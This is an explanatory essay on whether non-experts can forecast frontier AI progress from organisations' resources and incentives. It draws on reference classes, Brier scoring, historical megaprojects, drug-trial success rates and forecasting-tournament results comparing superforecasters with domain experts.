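# Can non-experts forecast frontier AI progress from organisational resources and incentives?

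## What is being forecast, by whom, and from what evidence?

AI forecasting means predicting, usually with a probability or a date, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and which organisations will build them. Forecasters include machine-learning researchers, economists, investors, officials and hobbyists who have never trained a model. People without technical training usually cannot judge the argument for a method, but they can see how much computing power, money and staff organisations devote to it, and who profits if it works. They may hope that this is enough evidence for a forecast.

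Suppose a civil servant advising on a research grant has to decide how far to believe a laboratory's claim that its new way of training models will produce, within three years, a system that can run a chemistry project from start to finish. She cannot follow the paper behind the claim, but she can find out that the laboratory has raised several billion dollars, leased a data centre and hired forty people from a rival, and that its founders need another round of funding by spring. An investor who reads the same announcement knows about as much and has to make the same judgement.

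### Three targets

Part of the civil servant's problem is judging how fast the whole field is moving. If AI systems are improving fast everywhere, someone may well automate chemistry projects soon, whatever happens to this laboratory. Forecasters usually measure the field's pace with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. They might ask, "Will any AI model score at least 90 per cent on this named benchmark by 31 December 2027?" A stranger could settle that question, and the answer does not depend on who reaches the score or how they do it.

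Whether an approach will succeed is a different forecasting target. Suppose a laboratory is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The laboratory claims that more of this training will cure a known weakness, such as losing track in long chains of reasoning. A fair question must hold everything else constant: "If the laboratory gives the same base model ten times as much reinforcement learning, will its error rate on this test at least halve by the end of next year?" Otherwise, an improvement caused by better data or a bigger model could be credited to reinforcement learning. Specialists also disagree about questions of this type. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and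 the researchers checked, says the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether existing methods will suffice, given more computing power and data, or whether something fundamentally new must come first.

A forecast can also concern the success of one laboratory, as in "Which company's model will stand first on this leaderboard on 31 December next year?" The answer can depend heavily on the date. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each briefly held top positions on benchmarks before the next one overtook it. A forecaster who understood the industry perfectly could still have named the wrong winner by getting the timing wrong by a week.

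A forecast can easily be right about one of these targets and wrong about another. The approach may work but a rival may profit from it, or the laboratory may take the lead with a method it never announced. Evidence about one target is also often of little use for another. A rise in spending across the industry helps predict the pace of the field, but it does little to show which of two rich laboratories will do better.

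The word "deliver" is also ambiguous, because the laboratory could keep its promise in a demonstration without giving the civil servant's universities anything they can use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. The gaps between these stages can vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. The step from product to user can be much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

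### What an outsider can look up

Much of the evidence available to the civil servant consists of resource indicators, which are observable measures of what an organisation puts in. Forecasters rely most on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would multiply by between 64 and 216 over her three years. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these figures publicly. Listed firms report their capital expenditure, the money they spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, in their accounts. Companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined total of more than $300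 billion in 2025. The press reports funding rounds and prominent hires.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and in capital investment as highly robust signals, and forecasts of specific dates as weak ones. They base these ratings on how consistent and independent a signal is, and say explicitly that the ratings do not measure how well it predicts a particular timeline. They also describe compute as necessary but not sufficient for capability. A separate empirical literature examines how much of a model's capability compute explains.

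The numbers are also less definite than they look. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, uses "FLOP per dollar" as an example. One analyst counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and another counts it as two, so their totals can differ by a factor of two even if they agree on the facts. The figure also depends on whether the chip works with 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The dollar amount can be ambiguous too. The essay considers a company like Inflection, which raises a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them a billion dollars for chips and data centres, so it is unclear how much the company has really spent.

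### Kinds of non-expert

"Non-expert" here means anyone without technical training in machine learning, a group that varies widely. Most members of the general public have no practice in making numerical forecasts, while superforecasters have a great deal. The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a forecasting tournament for IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the team recruited thousands of online volunteers, gave the title each year to the most accurate 2 per cent, and let them work together the following year. Even the ordinary volunteers were not representative of the public, since 83 per cent were men and 57 per cent had postgraduate training.

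Specialists in other fields are a third case, and the most important of them are economists. They know how technologies spread and how investment booms end. But Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists typically predict when a capability will exist, while economists predict when it will transform the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

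Machine-learning researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI progress, because knowing how a system works and knowing how likely it is to work by a certain date are different skills. The first comes from building and testing models. Forecasting skill depends more on finding comparable cases, turning a hunch into a number, and checking that number against events often enough to learn from the errors. A researcher may go through a whole career without anybody scoring her probabilities. Working closely with the technology does not guarantee an accurate view of its present effects either. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster.

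Sarma and colleagues say that there is no empirical basis for weighing forecasting skill against technical knowledge in AI. There is a decent argument that technical knowledge counts for more here than in, say, foreign elections, because predicting which abilities will appear as models grow requires understanding the research on how performance scales. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of studies that pit forecasters against specialists, gives this idea a confidence of only 40 per cent and suggests recruiting competent machine-learning professionals who are keen on forecasting. *Hurdles* warns that superforecasters who train on questions that close within months may learn that things change more slowly than people think, a habit that helps on short questions but could be ruinous on a ten-year one. The real test is how each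 group scores on AI questions, and there are still few such scores.

### Inside and outside views

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows how an expert can make a forecast without using relevant knowledge he already has. In the 1970s, Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, including that of Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average.

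The team carried on anyway. It finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

The team made its written estimates from an inside view, projecting forward from its own plan and its progress so far. Fox's second set of answers came from an outside view, which ignores how this case works at first and takes a baseline prediction from the record of similar cases. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for whatever is special about this case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. The textbook example is only an illustration. Kahneman calls the accuracy of its outside forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method, which he defends because a well-chosen class of cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

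A civil servant would get stuck choosing the reference class. She could count every AI laboratory that ever promised a breakthrough, or only those with billions in funding, which are few and mostly young. She could also use large state research programmes, or this laboratory's own earlier promises. Each choice could give her a different baseline, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

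The label "outside view" has also spread far beyond its original meaning. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people discussing AI applied it not only to reference classes but also to extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things called outside views and his list of things called inside views. He objected that reference classes have earned some respect, and that using the same label for gut feelings gives them credibility they haven't earned. He wanted people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. Keeping "outside view" for forecasts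 from similar cases, and using "trend extrapolation" for continuing a measure's past rate of change, addresses most of his complaint.

The distinction between outside and inside views matters when inferring success from funding, because people switch from one to the other without noticing. "Laboratories with this much funding have usually delivered" is an outside view, and testing it requires a list of such laboratories and their results. "Funding buys compute, and compute produces capability" is an inside view because it is a theory of how progress happens, and either step could fail.

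### Keeping score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is useful but limited. If three out of ten events happen, someone who gave each a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts didn't indicate which three to expect.

The usual remedy is the Brier score, which rewards calibration and discrimination together. It comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. For yes-or-no questions, the score in its common form is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

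B = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability stated, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an investor gives 80 per cent to "some model passes 90 per cent on the benchmark this year", and it happens. She also gives 30 per cent to "this laboratory leads the table in December", and it does not. Her errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her score is their average, 0.065. Saying 50 per cent both times would have earned 0.25. (Some studies add up the error on "yes" and the error on "no", which exactly doubles every figure.)

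Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 per cent.

Good forecasters score only modestly better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.13 points on mostly geopolitical questions, and prediction markets on sport beat it by only 0.04. Results on a handful of questions are therefore very little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

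Rare events make it even harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Hurdles* points out that if a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance each year, people who say roughly zero will have the better record until it strikes, which takes fifty years on average. Even after fifty years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who always said 2 per cent would have an average Brier score of 0.0196, barely better than the 0.0200 of one who always said zero. Sudden breakthroughs in AI, if they come, will raise the same problem.

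### Why AI questions are hard to score

A forecast can be scored only if people can tell whether the event happened, and the most discussed event in the subject, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require AI to match the best human professionals or to automate AI research itself. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to *Hurdles*, recalls at least five different ways of making "human-level AGI" precise. The choice of definition changes the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who predicts "AGI by 2035" without defining AGI can claim success, or deny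 failure, under a wide range of futures.

Precise questions can become poor measures of what people care about. Sarma and colleagues give "Will an AI system score above 90 per cent on MMLU by 2025?" as an example of a well-specified question. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, and anybody can check the score. But GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, after which many frontier models scored in the high 80s and the exam was little use for comparing them. GPT-4 could also guess missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that some of the test had leaked into its training data. Leaderboard rankings are no more reliable. Meta once entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the one it released.

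One partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. *Hurdles* credits the idea to a report from CSET, a Washington think tank, and concedes that it costs more and bores the forecasters.

Samotsvety defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the last two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This avoided a fixed list of names that a new lab could make obsolete. The definition is generous, and an outsider can check it as long as somebody keeps good records of compute. But because the definition selects labs by their compute, finding that leading labs use a great deal of compute is no evidence that compute made them succeed.

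## Why might money, chips, people and incentives predict success?

Someone who knows no machine learning can still argue that AI companies will succeed because of their resources. *AGI in sight* (2023), an essay by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a strong version of this argument. The writers saw a significant probability of AGI within five years, and could think of no obstacle likely to last more than six months once people worked on removing it. They asked readers who understood current systems whether any problem remained that AGI companies could not reliably overcome with their resources. A milder and more common version holds that so much talent and money now goes into AI that somebody will find a way around any bottleneck.

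Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The remaining obstacles yield to effort.
2. The leading laboratories can afford the effort.
3. They have strong reasons to make it.
4. So the obstacles will fall.

The civil servant can roughly check a laboratory's resources and incentives herself, but not whether effort will overcome the obstacles, because that is a question about machine learning. Anyone who predicts success from resources and incentives is therefore relying on a technical judgement, usually without noticing.

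### Do the obstacles yield to effort?

One reader, commenting on *AGI in sight*, called the six-month claim "absurdly far off the mark" and gave three counterexamples. DeepMind's AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach professional standard at the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was an internal project for at least three years before the *Nature* paper that made it famous. OpenAI's Dota system took at least two and a half years to match professionals at a restricted version of the video game. All three had large, well-funded teams, and the commenter thought the problems were unusually well suited to existing methods, so other obstacles could easily take longer.

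The examples are strong evidence against the six-month figure but much weaker evidence against the general idea, because all three projects succeeded. The commenter also conceded that computing power and the speed of research had improved since then, and that none of the projects had a whole company behind it.

Another reader objected that money can't solve many obstacles. Some research steps have to follow one another, for example, so doubling the staff does not halve the time. In other cases nobody knows what to try, and a bigger budget only pays for more guesses. But people can also mistake a shortage of money for a scientific problem. A third reader thought robots lagged behind chatbots mainly because they lacked scale. Laboratories had trained language models on thousands of chips and trillions of words, while the best robots numbered in the hundreds and cost hundreds of thousands of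 dollars each. An outsider who sees slow progress in robotics cannot easily tell whether more money would speed it up.

Conjecture also asked readers not to say publicly which obstacles they had in mind, presumably to avoid helping anyone remove them. This made the claim harder to test. One machine-learning reader offered to bet that ten authors from the field's main conferences would name more than ten distinct obstacles.

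A laboratory's chance of success depends on how many obstacles it faces and how many ways it has round each. If it has to clear ten obstacles, with an independent 90 per cent chance of clearing each, it clears all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If it faces only one obstacle and has three independent routes round it, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Money is therefore a good reason for optimism when it buys extra routes, but a much weaker one when many separate things all have to go right.

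### Means and motives

AI companies can spend money on a historic scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, spending on the American atomic bomb and Moon landing projects each peaked at 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. The $300 billion that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend in 2025 was about 1 per cent. This comparison overstates the AI effort, because some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing and the four companies are not working towards one shared goal.

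Whether a budget is big enough also depends on what the work will cost, which people often badly misjudge. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times as much. A forecaster who compared the budget with the estimate could have correctly predicted that the bomb would work while badly underestimating its cost. The project survived the overrun because the government kept paying. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque, although they knew almost nothing about the project. A laboratory that soon needs another funding round is much less able to survive such an overrun.

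Motives can fade before the work is finished. Conjecture took mission statements, such as DeepMind's aim to "solve intelligence", as evidence that companies were racing towards AGI. President Carter sounded at least as committed when he called the American response to the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". But funding for most of the government's energy research fell steadily during the 1980s, and oil prices had dropped sharply by 1986. That year, partly because energy was cheaper, the government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had set up to support large projects too risky for private industry. An AI laboratory could similarly find that polishing a product pays better than removing the obstacle the civil servant expects it to overcome.

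Apollo and Artemis, the two American Moon programmes, are decent evidence that committed funding speeds up a project when its engineers know roughly what to do. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, reports that Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, while NASA's own workforce grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Artemis has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, with little adjustment for engineering problems. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy asked Congress for the money, whereas Artemis is aiming for 2028, eleven years after it started. The comparison is imperfect because NASA also wants to build a lasting base this time.

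### Money as a cause and money as evidence

Funding can affect a forecast in two ways. It pays for chips and staff, which may cause progress, and it shows that somebody with money expected progress. Either effect can occur without the other. If a billionaire chose laboratories at random, his money would still buy chips, but it would be no evidence about which laboratory had good ideas. A well-informed investor who bought shares from a departing employee would show confidence in the laboratory without giving it any money.

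The more often investors fund approaches that will fail, the less funding should raise the civil servant's confidence in an approach. Suppose she thinks 30 out of 100 approaches of this kind will succeed, and investors fund 27 of those 30 (90 per cent) and 42 of the 70 that will fail (60 per cent). Of the 69 funded approaches, 27 succeed, so learning that an approach has funding should raise her estimate of its chance of success from 30 to 39 per cent.

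The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the approach will succeed than if it will fail. Here it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If investors funded only 20 per cent of the failures, the ratio would rise to 4.5 and the probability of success to 66 per cent.

| Share of failures that get funding | Likelihood ratio of funding | Chance of success if funded | Chance of success if unfunded |
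|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 66% | 5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30% | 30% |

When investors are generous, a lack of funding is stronger evidence than funding. When 60 per cent of failures are funded, learning that an approach has funding raises her forecast by only 9 points, while learning that it has none lowers it by 20. An approach that nobody will fund during an investment boom probably has something wrong with it.

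If every laboratory has billions of dollars, that fact doesn't help a forecaster predict which one will lead. Suppose five laboratories each have several billion, and she gives each a 20 per cent chance of leading in December. The eventual leader and the four losers will all have billions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimates stay at 20 per cent. Differences in spending might still help, but she would need evidence that the biggest spender usually wins.

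Large prizes make the argument from resources attractive, but they also make each investment weaker evidence that an approach will work. An investor who would get back 50 times her stake if an approach worked can expect a profit as long as its chance of working is above 2 per cent. Sensible investors therefore back many approaches that they expect to fail.

The forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. If ten investors had judged the approach independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be almost 58, which would raise her estimate from 30 to 96 per cent. If nine of them copied the first, her estimate should rise only to about 39 per cent. She should also check where the 30 per cent came from. If it was already the success rate of well-funded laboratories, this laboratory's funding is no reason to raise it.

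### Six expensive efforts

Past projects with large budgets give some evidence about whether effort overcomes obstacles. Each of the six below had at least several hundred million dollars, aimed at something nobody could build at the start, and began long enough ago for us to judge the result. The figures for the three American government programmes come from the Congressional Research Service and are in 2008 dollars. The other budgets are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

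| Effort | Budget | Goal | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | An atomic bomb | First estimate ran to 1944 | Successful test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | Land people on the Moon and return them | End of 1969 | Achieved in July 1969 |
| American energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | Varied, affordable and cleaner energy | No single date | Generally viewed as less successful |
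| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | $400 million | Computers that reason, using logic programming on parallel machines | Ten years | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | €600 million | A computer simulation of the human brain | Ten years | Brain atlases and research tools, but no such simulation |
| Self-driving cars, from about 2009 | Tens of billions of dollars | Cars that need no driver | Many companies promised them for around 2020 | By 2026, driverless taxis in a limited number of cities, but no car that can drive itself everywhere |

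Even the cost of Apollo is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service uses a total of $19.4 billion, not adjusted for inflation, but NASA told Congress in 1973 that the figure was $25.4 billion, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*.

The amount of money spent does not separate the successes from the rest. At its peak between 1975 and 1980, American energy research received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's annual average, and it cost more than Apollo in total. Only Apollo clearly succeeded by its original date. Self-driving cars are perhaps the most useful case for the civil servant, because they had a clear goal, a huge potential market and plenty of investors. Someone forecasting from resources in 2015 would have correctly predicted that driverless cars were coming, but almost any three-year forecast they made would have been wrong.

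A better explanation is that the successful projects started from known science. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (2010), a blog post sceptical of such analogies, describes the Manhattan Project and Apollo as narrow engineering projects whose science was already well developed. Physicists knew that a chain reaction should release enormous energy, and the hard part was making enough fissile material. The Human Brain Project had no comparable theory of how a brain produces thought, so nobody knew which details a simulation had to include.

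The engineers could also use known science to relate their inputs to measurable outputs, such as kilograms of plutonium or a rocket's thrust, and compare those outputs with what they needed. The Human Brain Project had no similar measure of how close it was to its goal. AI may have a partial equivalent in scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to the computing power used in training.

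These cases suggest that a fixed goal with flexible methods works better than a flexible goal. The Manhattan Project built plants for both uranium and plutonium because its leaders weren't sure which would work. The Fifth Generation project committed early to logic programming and special hardware, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted its machines. American energy research had flexible goals, but they sometimes conflicted. A new fuel could reduce dependence on imported oil and still be too dirty or expensive. A flexible goal is probably more useful to a company that can sell whatever its research produces, because the company may succeed even if its original approach fails.

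Who the customer is also matters. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that both projects served a single government customer and did not depend on widespread adoption. An AI laboratory that has to win over many separate universities has a harder task.

Six cases are too few to show how much each of the four possible explanations contributed. Known science seems the most convincing to me, but only because it comes with a mechanism: when engineers know what is missing, money can buy it.

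### Which cases belong in the class?

The table also can't give a success rate, because it lists efforts that people remember. Math Blog observes that governments have funded many giant research programmes, such as those on fusion reactors, in the hope of another Manhattan Project. People cite the Manhattan Project far more often than the programmes it inspired. They also remember spectacular failures, but tend to forget a project that spent $500 million and produced some fairly useful results.

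Drug development is one of the few fields where researchers can count the failures. Companies have strong incentives, spend heavily and must pass defined tests, and American law has required them to register clinical trials since 2007. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 industry programmes, each developing one drug for one disease, between 2000 and 2015. Of those that entered human trials, 13.8 per cent ended in approval.

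Even this rate depends heavily on how one counts. When Wong and colleagues used the older method of multiplying the success rates of each trial phase, without filling in missing trials, the same data gave 6.9 per cent. When they counted only each drug's lead disease, the rate was 21.6 per cent. Cancer drugs succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time and vaccines for infectious diseases 33.4 per cent. Anyone calculating a success rate for AI approaches would face similar choices, such as whether to include everything a laboratory tries or only its main approach.

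More recent figures are lower. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a paper from a company that sells such data, Chancellor (2024) puts the rate at 6.7 per cent for 2014 to 2023. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published studies and found an average failure rate of about 91 per cent in the 2010s, close to the 90 per cent of the 1960s. They attributed about 77 per cent of failures to biological causes, mostly drugs that were unsafe or did not work. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and this finding supports their case, but their overall failure rate is consistent with Chancellor's figure.

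A drug company cannot make a useless molecule work by paying for a larger trial, but it can pay to test another molecule. Medicine can therefore advance even though more than nine in ten candidates fail. An AI boom could likewise produce rapid progress even if most of the funded approaches fail.

Drug trials also show how informative selective funding can be. In Chancellor's figures, 47.3 per cent of programmes pass Phase I, 28 per cent of those pass Phase II, 55 per cent of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 91.8 per cent of those that pass Phase III. A drug entering Phase III therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of approval, compared with 6.7 per cent at the start. Every approved drug reaches Phase III, but only about 7 per cent of the programmes that eventually fail do, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14. Somebody who knows no pharmacology can therefore learn a lot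 from seeing that a company is paying for a Phase III trial. AI investors have no standard sequence of independent tests between funding rounds, so a later round is harder to interpret.

The choice of reference class can easily affect a forecast more than the funding does. Two civil servants might both apply the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example. If one starts from the 7 per cent success rate typical of recent drug programmes, she ends at 10 per cent. If the other thinks large engineering projects are the right comparison and starts at 60 per cent, he ends at 69 per cent. A forecaster would do better to give forecasts from several classes than to pick one and hide the choice, and should pick the classes before looking up their success rates.

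### More researchers for the same progress

Past success at overcoming obstacles can also hide how much more effort each new one takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, treat long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping roughly to that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was then. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8 per cent a year.

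Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. A later study by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States. The decline is even steeper in medicine. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new drug-testing methods, reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years since 1950.

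Chip companies sustained Moore's law, the exponential growth in chip density, for decades by spending more as they met one obstacle after another. This is good evidence that effort can overcome obstacles in a field with a clear measure of progress, but the effort had to keep growing. If research productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year and a company keeps the same number of researchers, its rate of progress will halve in about ten years. Growth in spending and staff may therefore matter more than their current size for forecasting the pace of AI progress.

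A comment published by Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* offers a reasonable objection to calling this a decline. It points out that after about 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. The objection changes what counts as an idea getting harder to find, but a company still has to hire just as many researchers to stay on the same exponential curve.

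No company can increase its spending exponentially for long. A laboratory that spends $10 billion this year and doubles its budget annually would be spending $320 billion a year in five years and more than $10 trillion a year in ten, about a third of the present American economy. A forecast that progress will continue because resources have grown quickly therefore depends on someone paying for the next few doublings, or on researchers needing less money for each one.

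## How accurate have non-experts been about AI, compared with experts?

The largest comparison of experts' and non-experts' AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they answered 172 questions, mostly about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

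Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The probabilities below are those each group gave to what actually happened. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

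| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
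| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives likelihood ratios, like the one for funding, that show how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. The four results are closely related. Three are language models' scores on written tests, two concern mathematics, and all reflect the same general improvement in models. Anyone who had guessed in 2022 that language models were about to improve quickly would have done well on every question. The civil servant could multiply the ratios, giving about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, only if the results were independent. If they amount to only one independent piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

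The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

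The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on all six questions. As a result, their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something useful, or they may have been as optimistic about their own field as other specialists are about theirs, and lucky that AI advanced quickly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tournament questions on which AI progress fell short of people's expectations, which it did not do on any of the four AI questions here.

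### How the public and simple rules did

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the middle of a group and its third percentile. This suggests that a civil servant who has never made numerical forecasts should not expect to match a superforecaster just because neither has studied machine learning, though the result covers every subject and does not measure the public's accuracy on AI separately.

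A non-expert might do well by following a simple rule. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or measures that moved slowly. Predicting no change would have been a terrible way to forecast AI benchmarks. The trend rule is more interesting, because even the median of all participants' forecasts did not beat it. That median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, and there is weak evidence that it beat "no change".

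*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, above all about the long-run dangers of AI. Their better record of forecasting AI benchmarks does not show that they are right about those dangers. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

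More evidence will arrive in 2030, the deadline for a forecast on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts gave it 9 per cent. The participants also forecast much slower growth in AI spending than Epoch AI did, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

### Steinhardt's contests

Before the tournament, from December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index collected 2,700 predictions on 100 AI questions that they had drawn up from interviews. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the community's average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146, which is better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score. The result is respectable, but many questions were still open, and the score does not compare the community with machine-learning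 researchers.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, used the forecasting company Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 per cent on MATH by mid-2022, but the best model reached 50.3 per cent. Steinhardt recalled that he and the other experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress, if anything by more. He then decided to publish his own forecasts for the following year, which made it possible to compare an expert's forecasts with those of the Hypermind forecasters.

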